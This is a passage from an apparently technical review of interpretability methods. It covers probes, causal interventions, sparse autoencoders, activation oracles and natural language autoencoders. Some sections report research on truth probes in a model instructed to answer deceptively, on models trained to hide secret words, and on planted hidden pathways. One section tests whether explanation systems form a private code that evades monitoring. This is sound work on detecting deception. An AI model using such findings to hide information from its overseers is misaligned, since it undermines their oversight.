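Emneby and colleagues use this comparison to explain why the birth-year probe described earlier had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B's answers. They attribute the failure to how ordinary least squares sets the probe's weights and propose using ridge regression instead. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, so it is the same as ordinary least squares when λ = 0.

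The argument is easiest to follow in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the total error splits into a separate problem for each one. Let z_j be example j's coordinate along one component and f_j its target value, both measured from their averages. The weight w on that component minimizes

L(w) = Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

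At the minimum the slope is zero:

2 Σ_j z_j (w z_j − f_j) + 2λw = 0

Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the component's variance.

In any finite sample, a component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. This covariance is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target, and n is the sample size. Without a penalty, the component's weight is this covariance divided by σ², or about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

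The table shows this calculation for 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. The real component has a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.001 | 0.000011 (noise) | 11 | 0.00001 |
| Real | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

With λ = 10,000, the penalty adds 1.25 to each variance. That is more than a million times the variance of the unused component but only slightly more than the variance of the real one.

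The unused component barely affects the readings, because its weight is 11 and its typical coordinate is 0.001, which gives a contribution of 0.011. However, it has 99.8% of the squared weight, so the probe's direction lies about 87 degrees from the real component. If a researcher takes two inputs whose real components differ by 1 and swaps their values along the probe's direction, the real component moves by only 0.002. The probe can therefore read the target from the real component even though an intervention along the probe's direction leaves that component almost unchanged.

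Llama-2-7B has 4,096 components at each layer. Even if none of these components were related to birth year, their combined chance correlations with it would give an unpenalised probe an expected R² of about 0.51 on its own 8,000 training examples.

Statisticians have known since at least 1970 that ordinary least squares amplifies noise in this way. They usually worry that the fit will predict new data badly. Emneby and colleagues point out that the amplified noise can also make the direction unsuitable for interventions, even when the fit predicts well.

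### Belief states in a small transformer

The first testbed is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states (three in this case) and emits a visible symbol at each step. An ideal predictor tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The belief state determines the exact probability of each next symbol, so the correct output after an intervention is known.

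In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-entry activations on this process and found that linear probes recovered the belief state almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the same network using every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, each weighted by its probability. They then shifted the activation to move the belief from three starting points to 496 targets, and compared the network's output with the output that each target belief implies.

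Their second testbed is the birth-year task, described in the next subsection. The table gives the results for both testbeds. All errors are mean squared errors, and the ridge probes are the ones with the lowest intervention error.

| Testbed | Direction | Reading error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
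| Belief state | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Belief state | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth year | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the belief states, the unpenalised probe read about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its intervention error was about 100 times larger. A single component with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight.

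The dataset contained every sequence, so sampling noise can't explain this. The component must have a small covariance with the belief state for some other reason, which Emneby and colleagues don't identify, and dividing by a tiny variance still inflates that covariance. The covariance also persists on new data. When they held out a fifth of the sequences, the unpenalised probe still read the held-out ones about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe and still had no effect on the output.

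### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

For the birth-year task, Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They took the activation at the last token of the name at layer 8, where interventions had the strongest effect in a search over layers. They used the expected decade as the output, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the model's probability for each as the next digit. After each swap, the expected decade should match the source person's decade.

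Swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left an error of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1 and the DAS direction to 6.4. The root-mean-square errors are 3.7, 2.7 and 2.5 decades, so even the DAS direction gives only partial control. Some of the remaining error may come from the model's uncertainty about birth years, which no swap could remove. The rest of the birth-year information may lie in other directions, tokens or layers. Copying the whole activation from source to base would have shown the most a swap at this site could achieve, but Emneby and colleagues do not report that comparison.

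With a fifth of the prompts held out, the unpenalised probe's reading error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones. The ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. For a regression with 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, standard theory predicts that error on new data will be about 7.7 times the training error. The unpenalised probe's ratio is 7.6, so ordinary overfitting is enough to explain the difference.

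Two further checks support the noise explanation. Emneby and colleagues measured each component's covariance with birth year on prompts they had not used to define the components, and 3,976 of the 4,096 covariances were within three standard errors of zero. They also tested whether many individually inactive components might have an effect in combination, by restricting DAS to the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe. DAS found no direction that changed the predicted decade.

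The most informative result is the agreement between ridge and DAS. Ridge regression fits its weights only to birth years, and intervention results were used only to choose λ from about a dozen values. Yet the chosen direction was 26.3 degrees from the DAS direction, while two random directions in a space this large would be almost perpendicular. The ridge direction also has little overlap with the activations' top principal component, which has a variance of 25,570 compared with 3.8 along the ridge direction, so ridge doesn't simply favour whatever varies most.

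As the ridge penalty λ rose, the intervention error fell and then rose again, while the reading error rose throughout. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one with the lowest intervention error. Their evidence comes from one language model and one small network. Their derivation shows that unpenalised probes are prone to this failure, but it does not show that ridge will find a direction the model uses.

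The derivation also covers only regression, but many probes are logistic, and a logistic probe's direction can depend on the penalty too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a logistic truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had 98% to 100% training accuracy at every penalty tried. But only about 4 of the 30 dictionary features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were also in the unpenalised probe's top 30.

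### A direction that works can still be a poor measurement

The DAS direction for birth year had the largest effect on the output, but it was the worst of the three for reading the year. Its reading error was 0.689, which is an R² of 0.31 because the target has a variance of 1, compared with 0.75 for ridge.

A good probe can cancel out noise by using information that later layers ignore. Suppose one entry of an activation holds the birth year plus some unrelated quantity, a second entry holds only the unrelated quantity, and later layers use only the first entry. A probe that subtracts the second entry from the first reads the year exactly, but swapping along the probe's direction moves the first entry by only half of the difference in years. Swapping the first entry itself transfers the whole difference, along with the unrelated quantity, but that entry alone gives a noisy reading of the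 year.

For this reason, evidence that a direction affects the output doesn't show that readings along it are accurate. Someone who wants to monitor a quantity should test how accurate the direction's readings are on new inputs, even if intervening on it has already changed the output as expected.

### Which parts of a readable pattern have an effect

Interventions can also separate the parts of a pattern visible in the activations that affect the output from the parts that don't. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, did this for the periodic number codes. They used DAS to find directions that together control a model's answer to addition and subtraction problems with results from 0 to 99. In Gemma4-12B-it, they found 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. Swapping all 22 produced the source problem's complete answer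 in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and whether the problem was given as text or as an image.

They then ranked the directions by how closely each one aligned with waves of fixed periods. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the 11 most wave-like directions recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, swapping the 11 most wave-like directions recovered about 23% and swapping the other 11 recovered about 7%, so most of the effect appeared only when both sets were swapped together. This may be because the score counts only complete, exact answers. When they shifted activations directly along the waves, the intended number became the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B but in only about 5%, close to chance, in Gemma4-12B-it.

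Both models showed periodic structure, so finding it is not enough to conclude that a model depends on it. This does not contradict the evidence for a helix in GPT-J, because Juan and colleagues studied other models and looked at how they represent the answer just before they output it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* applies a similar division to a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's direction entirely flipped 18% of the model's answers between "true" and "false", so the direction did affect the output. Further experiments tested which dictionary features accounted for this effect. Removing features that ranked high both for alignment with the probe and for influence on the answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high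 only for alignment flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Removing 16 shared features flipped about twice as many answers as removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain this difference, because the shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the probe-aligned ones. The model kept giving valid "true" or "false" answers throughout. The gap was narrower when the study ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

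The flips did not make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal took away evidence for "true" regardless of the statement, so the test showed that the features influence the answer, but not that they track truth.

### Effects that an intervention creates

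An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't use on real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this can happen. Its example combines a disconnected direction, where activations vary but later layers ignore the variation, with a dormant direction, where activations don't vary but later layers would respond if they did.

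Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example in which activations have two entries. The source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second entry, so copying the whole source activation into the base has no effect on the output. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between the two entries, (0.71, 0.71), does have an effect. The activations differ by 0.71 along that direction, so the swap adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5) to the base activation. This changes the second entry by 0.5, and therefore the output, even though the source and base have the same second entry.

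Tanyel and Ayvaz derive a general rule from this. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g list how strongly the output responds to each entry. For small changes,

effect of swapping along v = (g · v)(v · Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

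Effects larger than that of copying the whole activation are common when the training objective rewards them. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation reproduces the source's output exactly. When the loss kept rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer, copying along a single direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgement of movie reviews three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Across fourteen models, they brought the two effects close together by changing only the loss, so that it penalised the squared difference between them. They conclude that a larger effect is not by itself better evidence, and that researchers should also report the effect of copying the whole activation.

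This criticism applies less to the birth-year experiment. Emneby and colleagues trained DAS on the squared difference from the source person's decade, which penalises overshooting as well as undershooting.

Researchers disagree about how often hidden pathways matter in practice. Grant and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways. Wu and colleagues had earlier questioned how often such pathways produce misleading results in real models.

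Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could activate when an intervention produced unusual activity. DAS readily found these pathways on a task where the model chooses "he" or "she". When the pathways worked by driving individual neurons outside their normal range, they contributed most of the model's decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On subject–verb agreement, that share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

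Checking how far the changed activation lies from normal ones did not reliably identify false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures separated false successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so the false ones were usually closer to normal activations. It worked better to rerun the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its normal range, and measure how much of the effect disappeared.

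Liu and Chen applied that test to the same four models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, whether the intervention copied the whole activation, added an average difference, or used ordinary DAS. This is reassuring, but the test can miss false successes in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with at least 80% of false successes that involved neurons outside their range.

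The exceptions came from a more artificial search, in which Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the few strongest principal components. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B then relied on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

Swapping is less risky than adding an arbitrary amount, but it guarantees a normal value only along v. In the example with the unused component, a swap along the unpenalised direction moves that component by about 0.045, or 45 times its standard deviation.

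### When nothing happens

If an intervention has no effect, the model may still use the quantity. The unpenalised birth-year probe had no effect, although another direction in the same layer did, so its failure is evidence about the probe rather than about whether the model uses birth year there. The effect can also depend on the layer. Cacioli's size direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a more specific effect at an early layer than at the layer with the clearest geometry.

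DAS avoids the problem of a badly fitted probe, but it can also fail to find the quantity. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit additions, in two versions of a model from different stages of post-training. The swaps should have changed one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, they produced the exact predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. The learned regions took up about half of the activation space, so the search had not isolated a small carry component. But the search covered only four layers and two token positions, and it assumed that the carry is in a linear subspace. The model might store carries at another layer, spread them over several tokens or encode them nonlinearly. Later layers might also compensate for the change.

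A researcher can also miss an effect by looking for it in the wrong place. Juan and colleagues split their 22 directions in Gemma4-12B-it into 9 aligned with the directions the output layer uses to choose between digits, and 13 that the output layer cannot read. Swapping only the 13 produced the source problem's complete answer in just 3% to 6% of cases. This low rate understates their effect, because the model writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time and the 13 directions influence the second digit. Juan and colleagues showed this with pairs of source problems whose answers shared their first digit, such as 52 and 57, taking the 9 directions from the first problem and the 13 from the second. The model still wrote the shared first digit, and in 77.6% of cases its most probable next digit was then the second digit of the second problem's answer (the 7 in 57).

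## Reading kind and strength with dictionary features and written descriptions

The readouts covered so far require the researcher to name a quantity first. Someone who doesn't know what an activation contains needs a readout that shows both what is present and how much of it there is. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features with a value for each, and activation verbalisers produce a description in words. With both methods, the amount is harder to read than the kind.

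### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of values z, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

ĥ = b + z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m

Each d_i is the direction of one dictionary feature, and b is a constant vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective:

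loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The classic L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values in z. Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions with values 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone with the value 2. The penalty is therefore lower when the single feature is used. The kind is read from which features are active, and the strength from their values.

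Features come without labels. A person or a language model writes a label after looking at texts that activate the feature, and the label is a hypothesis that needs testing on new texts.

An inactive feature doesn't prove that its concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs where the broader one also applies. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found another cause in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. One autoencoder had a closely matching direction for each of the 22 features the network represented well, but two of these dictionary features never activated when the input contained the feature they matched. The network had stored each of those two features as the exact opposite of another feature, and the autoencoder used one direction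 for both. Because its encoder could only give positive values, that direction could activate for only one of them.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let feature values go negative so that one feature could cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". But in their blinded audit, the positive and negative sides of a feature rarely had identifiable opposite meanings.

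### Why L1 values come out too small

The L1 penalty selects features by making large values costly, which also lowers the values of the features it keeps. Take a single feature whose direction has length 1, and let x be the activation's true component along it. With the factor of one half that Wieciech and colleagues use in the classical objective, the autoencoder should choose the z that minimises

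½(x − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

Setting the slope to zero gives z = x − λ when x is larger than λ, and z = 0 otherwise. Every positive strength is therefore read as lower than it is, a bias called shrinkage. With λ = 0.3, a true strength of 2.0 becomes 1.7 and a true strength of 0.5 becomes 0.2, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to 8.5. Every strength of 0.3 or less becomes 0.

The amount each active value loses depends on which other features are active, because features overlap. For two active features whose directions have a cosine of c, the same calculation gives a loss of λ / (1 + c) each. With λ = 0.3, that is 0.2 when the cosine is 0.5 and 0.6 when it is −0.5, so a reader cannot correct the values by adding back the same amount for every input.

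Bal measured shrinkage with a test proposed by Gao and colleagues. The test keeps the decoder and each activation's set of active features fixed, and refits only the feature values to minimise the reconstruction error. If the original values were the best ones for those features, refitting would change nothing. Bal compared an L1 autoencoder with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and has no penalty on size. Both had about four active features per activation, and the test used 5,000 held-out activations from the toy network.

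| Autoencoder | Average change in active values | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 values were too low on average, as the theory predicts. The TopK values had no such bias, but refitting still removed almost two thirds of their error, so many individual values must have been too high or too low. An unbiased average therefore gives little assurance that the value of one feature on one input is accurate. The test also covers only one level of sparsity in one toy network, so the 22.5% doesn't carry over to autoencoders trained on language models.

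Gated autoencoders avoid shrinkage by calculating separately whether a feature is active and what its value is. A gate marks the feature as active if its activation exceeds a threshold. The sparsity penalty acts on the gate, and the threshold is not subtracted from the value. With a threshold of 0.3 and no other rescaling, strengths of 2.0 and 0.5 would keep their values, and therefore their ratio of 4, but a weak signal of 0.2 would still become 0.

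### What a feature value can be compared with

Feature values have no natural unit. Doubling the length of the direction d_i and halving the value z_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so (0.6, 0.8) with the value 2 and (1.2, 1.6) with the value 1 describe the same activation. An L1 autoencoder with free decoder lengths could therefore lower its penalty by making its directions longer and its values smaller, without making the code any sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise recording how a study normalised its decoder, because that choice changes the scale of the values.

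Fixing the length of a feature's decoder vector makes the feature's value a distance in activation space, but that distance depends on how researchers prepared the activations. For example, OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation before encoding it. Their values therefore measure a feature relative to the size of the token's activation, so the same value can correspond to different absolute amounts at two tokens.

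The safest comparison is between values of the same feature, from the same autoencoder, on different inputs. A value of 6 for one feature and 3 for another doesn't mean that the model represents the first concept twice as strongly. To compare two features, a researcher needs a common yardstick, such as how much each one changes the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded change to the original activation:

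h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

D contains the feature directions, and z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit. Replacing h with its full reconstruction would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect would not come from the edit alone.

### How a few very large activations disturb the features

In many language models, a few entries of the activation become extremely large at a few tokens. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention largely regardless of their content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations.

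This makes the usual score for autoencoders, the share of variance explained, hard to interpret. Reconstructing one direction well is enough for a high score:

unexplained share outside the component ≈ total unexplained share / share of variance outside the component

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, so they could have missed much of a quantity that varies outside that component.

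Massive activations also affect which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose the large component is (10, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) and the value 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and values of 6.25 each, because their second entries cancel. The training objective of a TopK autoencoder with room for both features doesn't favor either solution, so the outcome depends on the random initialization. The value 6.25 then reflects how one training run divided the component. Removing one of the pair leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which can harm the model's predictions and make the removed feature look important.

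Delisle and Tan found this pattern when they ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second training run. For 50 features picked at random, the average was 19 to 27.

An L1 penalty largely fixes this problem, though it also causes shrinkage. The two-feature solution has values that sum to 12.5 instead of 10, so a penalty on size favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Gated autoencoders don't penalise the values themselves, and the share that recurred ranged from 11% on GPT-2 to 99% on Llama-3.1-8B.

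Removing the first principal component before training, and adding it back to the reconstruction, also works. In the affected models, this raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also made some labels more trustworthy. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each of the 100 most important features and another use the descriptions to predict where the features would be active. The predictions' AUROC rose from 0.551, barely above chance, to 0.732 on Pythia-1.4B, but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

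Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred between runs. A feature that matches a concept well in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another trained on the same model, so anyone using its value as a measurement should check whether the feature recurs across several runs.

### Activation oracles discard a vector's length

An activation verbaliser describes activations in text instead of listing features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of a target model. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target and is trained on about a million examples. The examples are questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

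The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. After an early layer, the method adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖ gives v a length of 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the length of the oracle's own activation. This lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers and sources without separate tuning, but it discards their original lengths. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, then v = (0, 2) and v = (0, 20) both produce (3, 9). The oracle gets the same input in both cases, so its answers can't distinguish them, although it might estimate a length if length and direction are correlated.

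A quantity encoded in the vector's direction can survive. Suppose the second entry encodes the quantity and the first stays at 10:

| Activation | Second entry after scaling to length 1 | Relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 0.10 | 1 |
| (10, 3) | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| (10, 30) | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The order survives, but a thirtyfold difference shrinks to less than tenfold. If the other entry also varied, even the order could change.

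The loss matters most when the length is what a researcher wants to measure. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The answers helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a specialised method. But the oracle would receive the same input for a small change as for one ten times as large in the same direction. A researcher who needs the size can record it before the injection or fit a probe to the original activation.

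### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations without a set question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. As Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, set out, it has two parts. A verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Both first learn from pairs of activations and summaries. The verbaliser then writes several explanations for each activation and gets a reward for each one:

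reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Both h and the reconstruction ĥ have length 1, so the method ignores magnitude, as activation oracles do. It also gives little reward for describing a small component. If a quantity contributes a component of length 0.1 to h, a reconstruction that omits only this component has a squared error of about 0.01.

The reward also fails to credit some informative explanations. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely directions, up, down, left and right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of them, but left and right average to zero, as all four do, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't change and the reward doesn't increase. They propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. "Horizontal" then helps because it excludes directions that the noisy copy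 alone leaves possible.

### Whether descriptions say more than the input text

A description can be accurate without revealing anything about the target model, because the verbaliser may just recover the input text and answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. It compared two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, with a baseline that received the input text and the question but no activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training, while LIT trains the copy first, as activation oracles do. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

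| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline plays the same role as the floor for a probe, and neither method beat it on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most question types. When they gave the verbaliser knowledge that the target lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that the methods read anything beyond the input text, though these results don't rule it out.

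Better tests use facts that aren't in the prompt, so correct answers can't come from its text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave an oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models. Its accuracy was low. For the three open models, the oracle correctly named attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy was 35%.

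The evidence is stronger for secret words. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on models trained to hint at one of 20 words without saying it. Without activations, an oracle's input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. With activations, the oracles' free-text answers were right 22% to 43% of the time. The oracles were evidently reading something the text did not state, although a word taught by fine-tuning may be easier to read than a state that arises naturally.

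An oracle can also fail to report something that is readable. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on Qwen3-8B models that hid a word, expecting each oracle to become especially good at reading the word hidden by its own model. For models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Linear probes could still decode the word inside these oracles. Training had apparently taught them to leave out a word that was always present, so an oracle's failure to report something is only weak evidence that it is absent.

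### Confabulated descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often confabulate, adding fluent details with no basis in the input. Lek and colleagues examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. A language model split each explanation into separate claims, checked them against the source text, and classified 76% to 93% of them as unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the source text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly mentioned a real name but included three different wrong ones.

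The same explanations contained a lot of correct information. A second language model, given only the explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also checked whether explanations captured details, using pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the second model assigned the correct answer about 1.8 to 3 times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the explanation of the other text. Within a few hundred updates, that ratio rose to between 3.3 and 11.

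A claim counts as unsupported here if the source text doesn't support it, even if it correctly describes something the target model inferred. The figures therefore overstate how often explanations are wrong about the activation, though such inferences can't account for three incompatible names for one person.

When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with reconstruction quality, but the index and reconstruction quality rose over the same training runs, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more unsupported claims. Flow-NLA limited the increase in claims and defects while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

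Training can still reward a wrong detail if it helps the reconstructor. An invented surname, for instance, may point to the right region of activation space because the text does concern someone's surname. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner (2026) in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although some gave much less plausible explanations than others. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the claims in an explanation are true.

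One possible explanation is that the verbaliser and reconstructor develop a private code, in which words lose their ordinary meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one released autoencoder for such a code by having another model reword its explanations. The rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from an unrelated explanation, so this autoencoder relied mostly on ordinary meaning.

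Denamganaï also tested how specific the explanations were. The reconstructor turned each explanation into a vector, and the explanation whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The original explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with versions of itself in which one claim had been made false (sample size 35, standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is compatible with chance. The test assumed that the original explanation was true, but Lek and colleagues found many claims to be unsupported, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another. That would make the autoencoder look less discriminating than it is.

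An explanation may therefore be reliable about the topic but unreliable about a particular name or amount. For example, if an explanation describes a text as mentioning a temperature of 30 degrees, the reference to temperature is more trustworthy than the number.

### How sure an oracle is

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even with little basis, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to attach a confidence to an oracle's answer, using 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones and its calibration error, the average gap between the confidence and the share of right answers. Each range covers the four oracles.

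| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer it wrote | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

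The written number was useless because Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong.

Scoring the candidate words directly also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. In free text, most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real answer. The oracles therefore had more information than their free-text answers showed. But scoring candidates requires a list that includes the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal won't have one. Without such a list or labelled examples to tune a method on, agreement among repeated answers is the safest choice.

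None of these numbers measures strength. An oracle that gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 is probably right that the word is "blue", but the target model may represent that word either strongly or faintly.

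## Comparing stated confidence with the internal signal

Researchers can check a number probe's output against the prompt, but no prompt contains the right value for a model's confidence. They can only check whether the model's answer was correct and compare that with the several quantities called confidence.

### Three quantities called confidence

- The answer probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the answer it chose.
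- A probe's estimate of correctness comes from a classifier that researchers fit to activations, using labels for which answers were right.
- The stated confidence is the percentage or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is.

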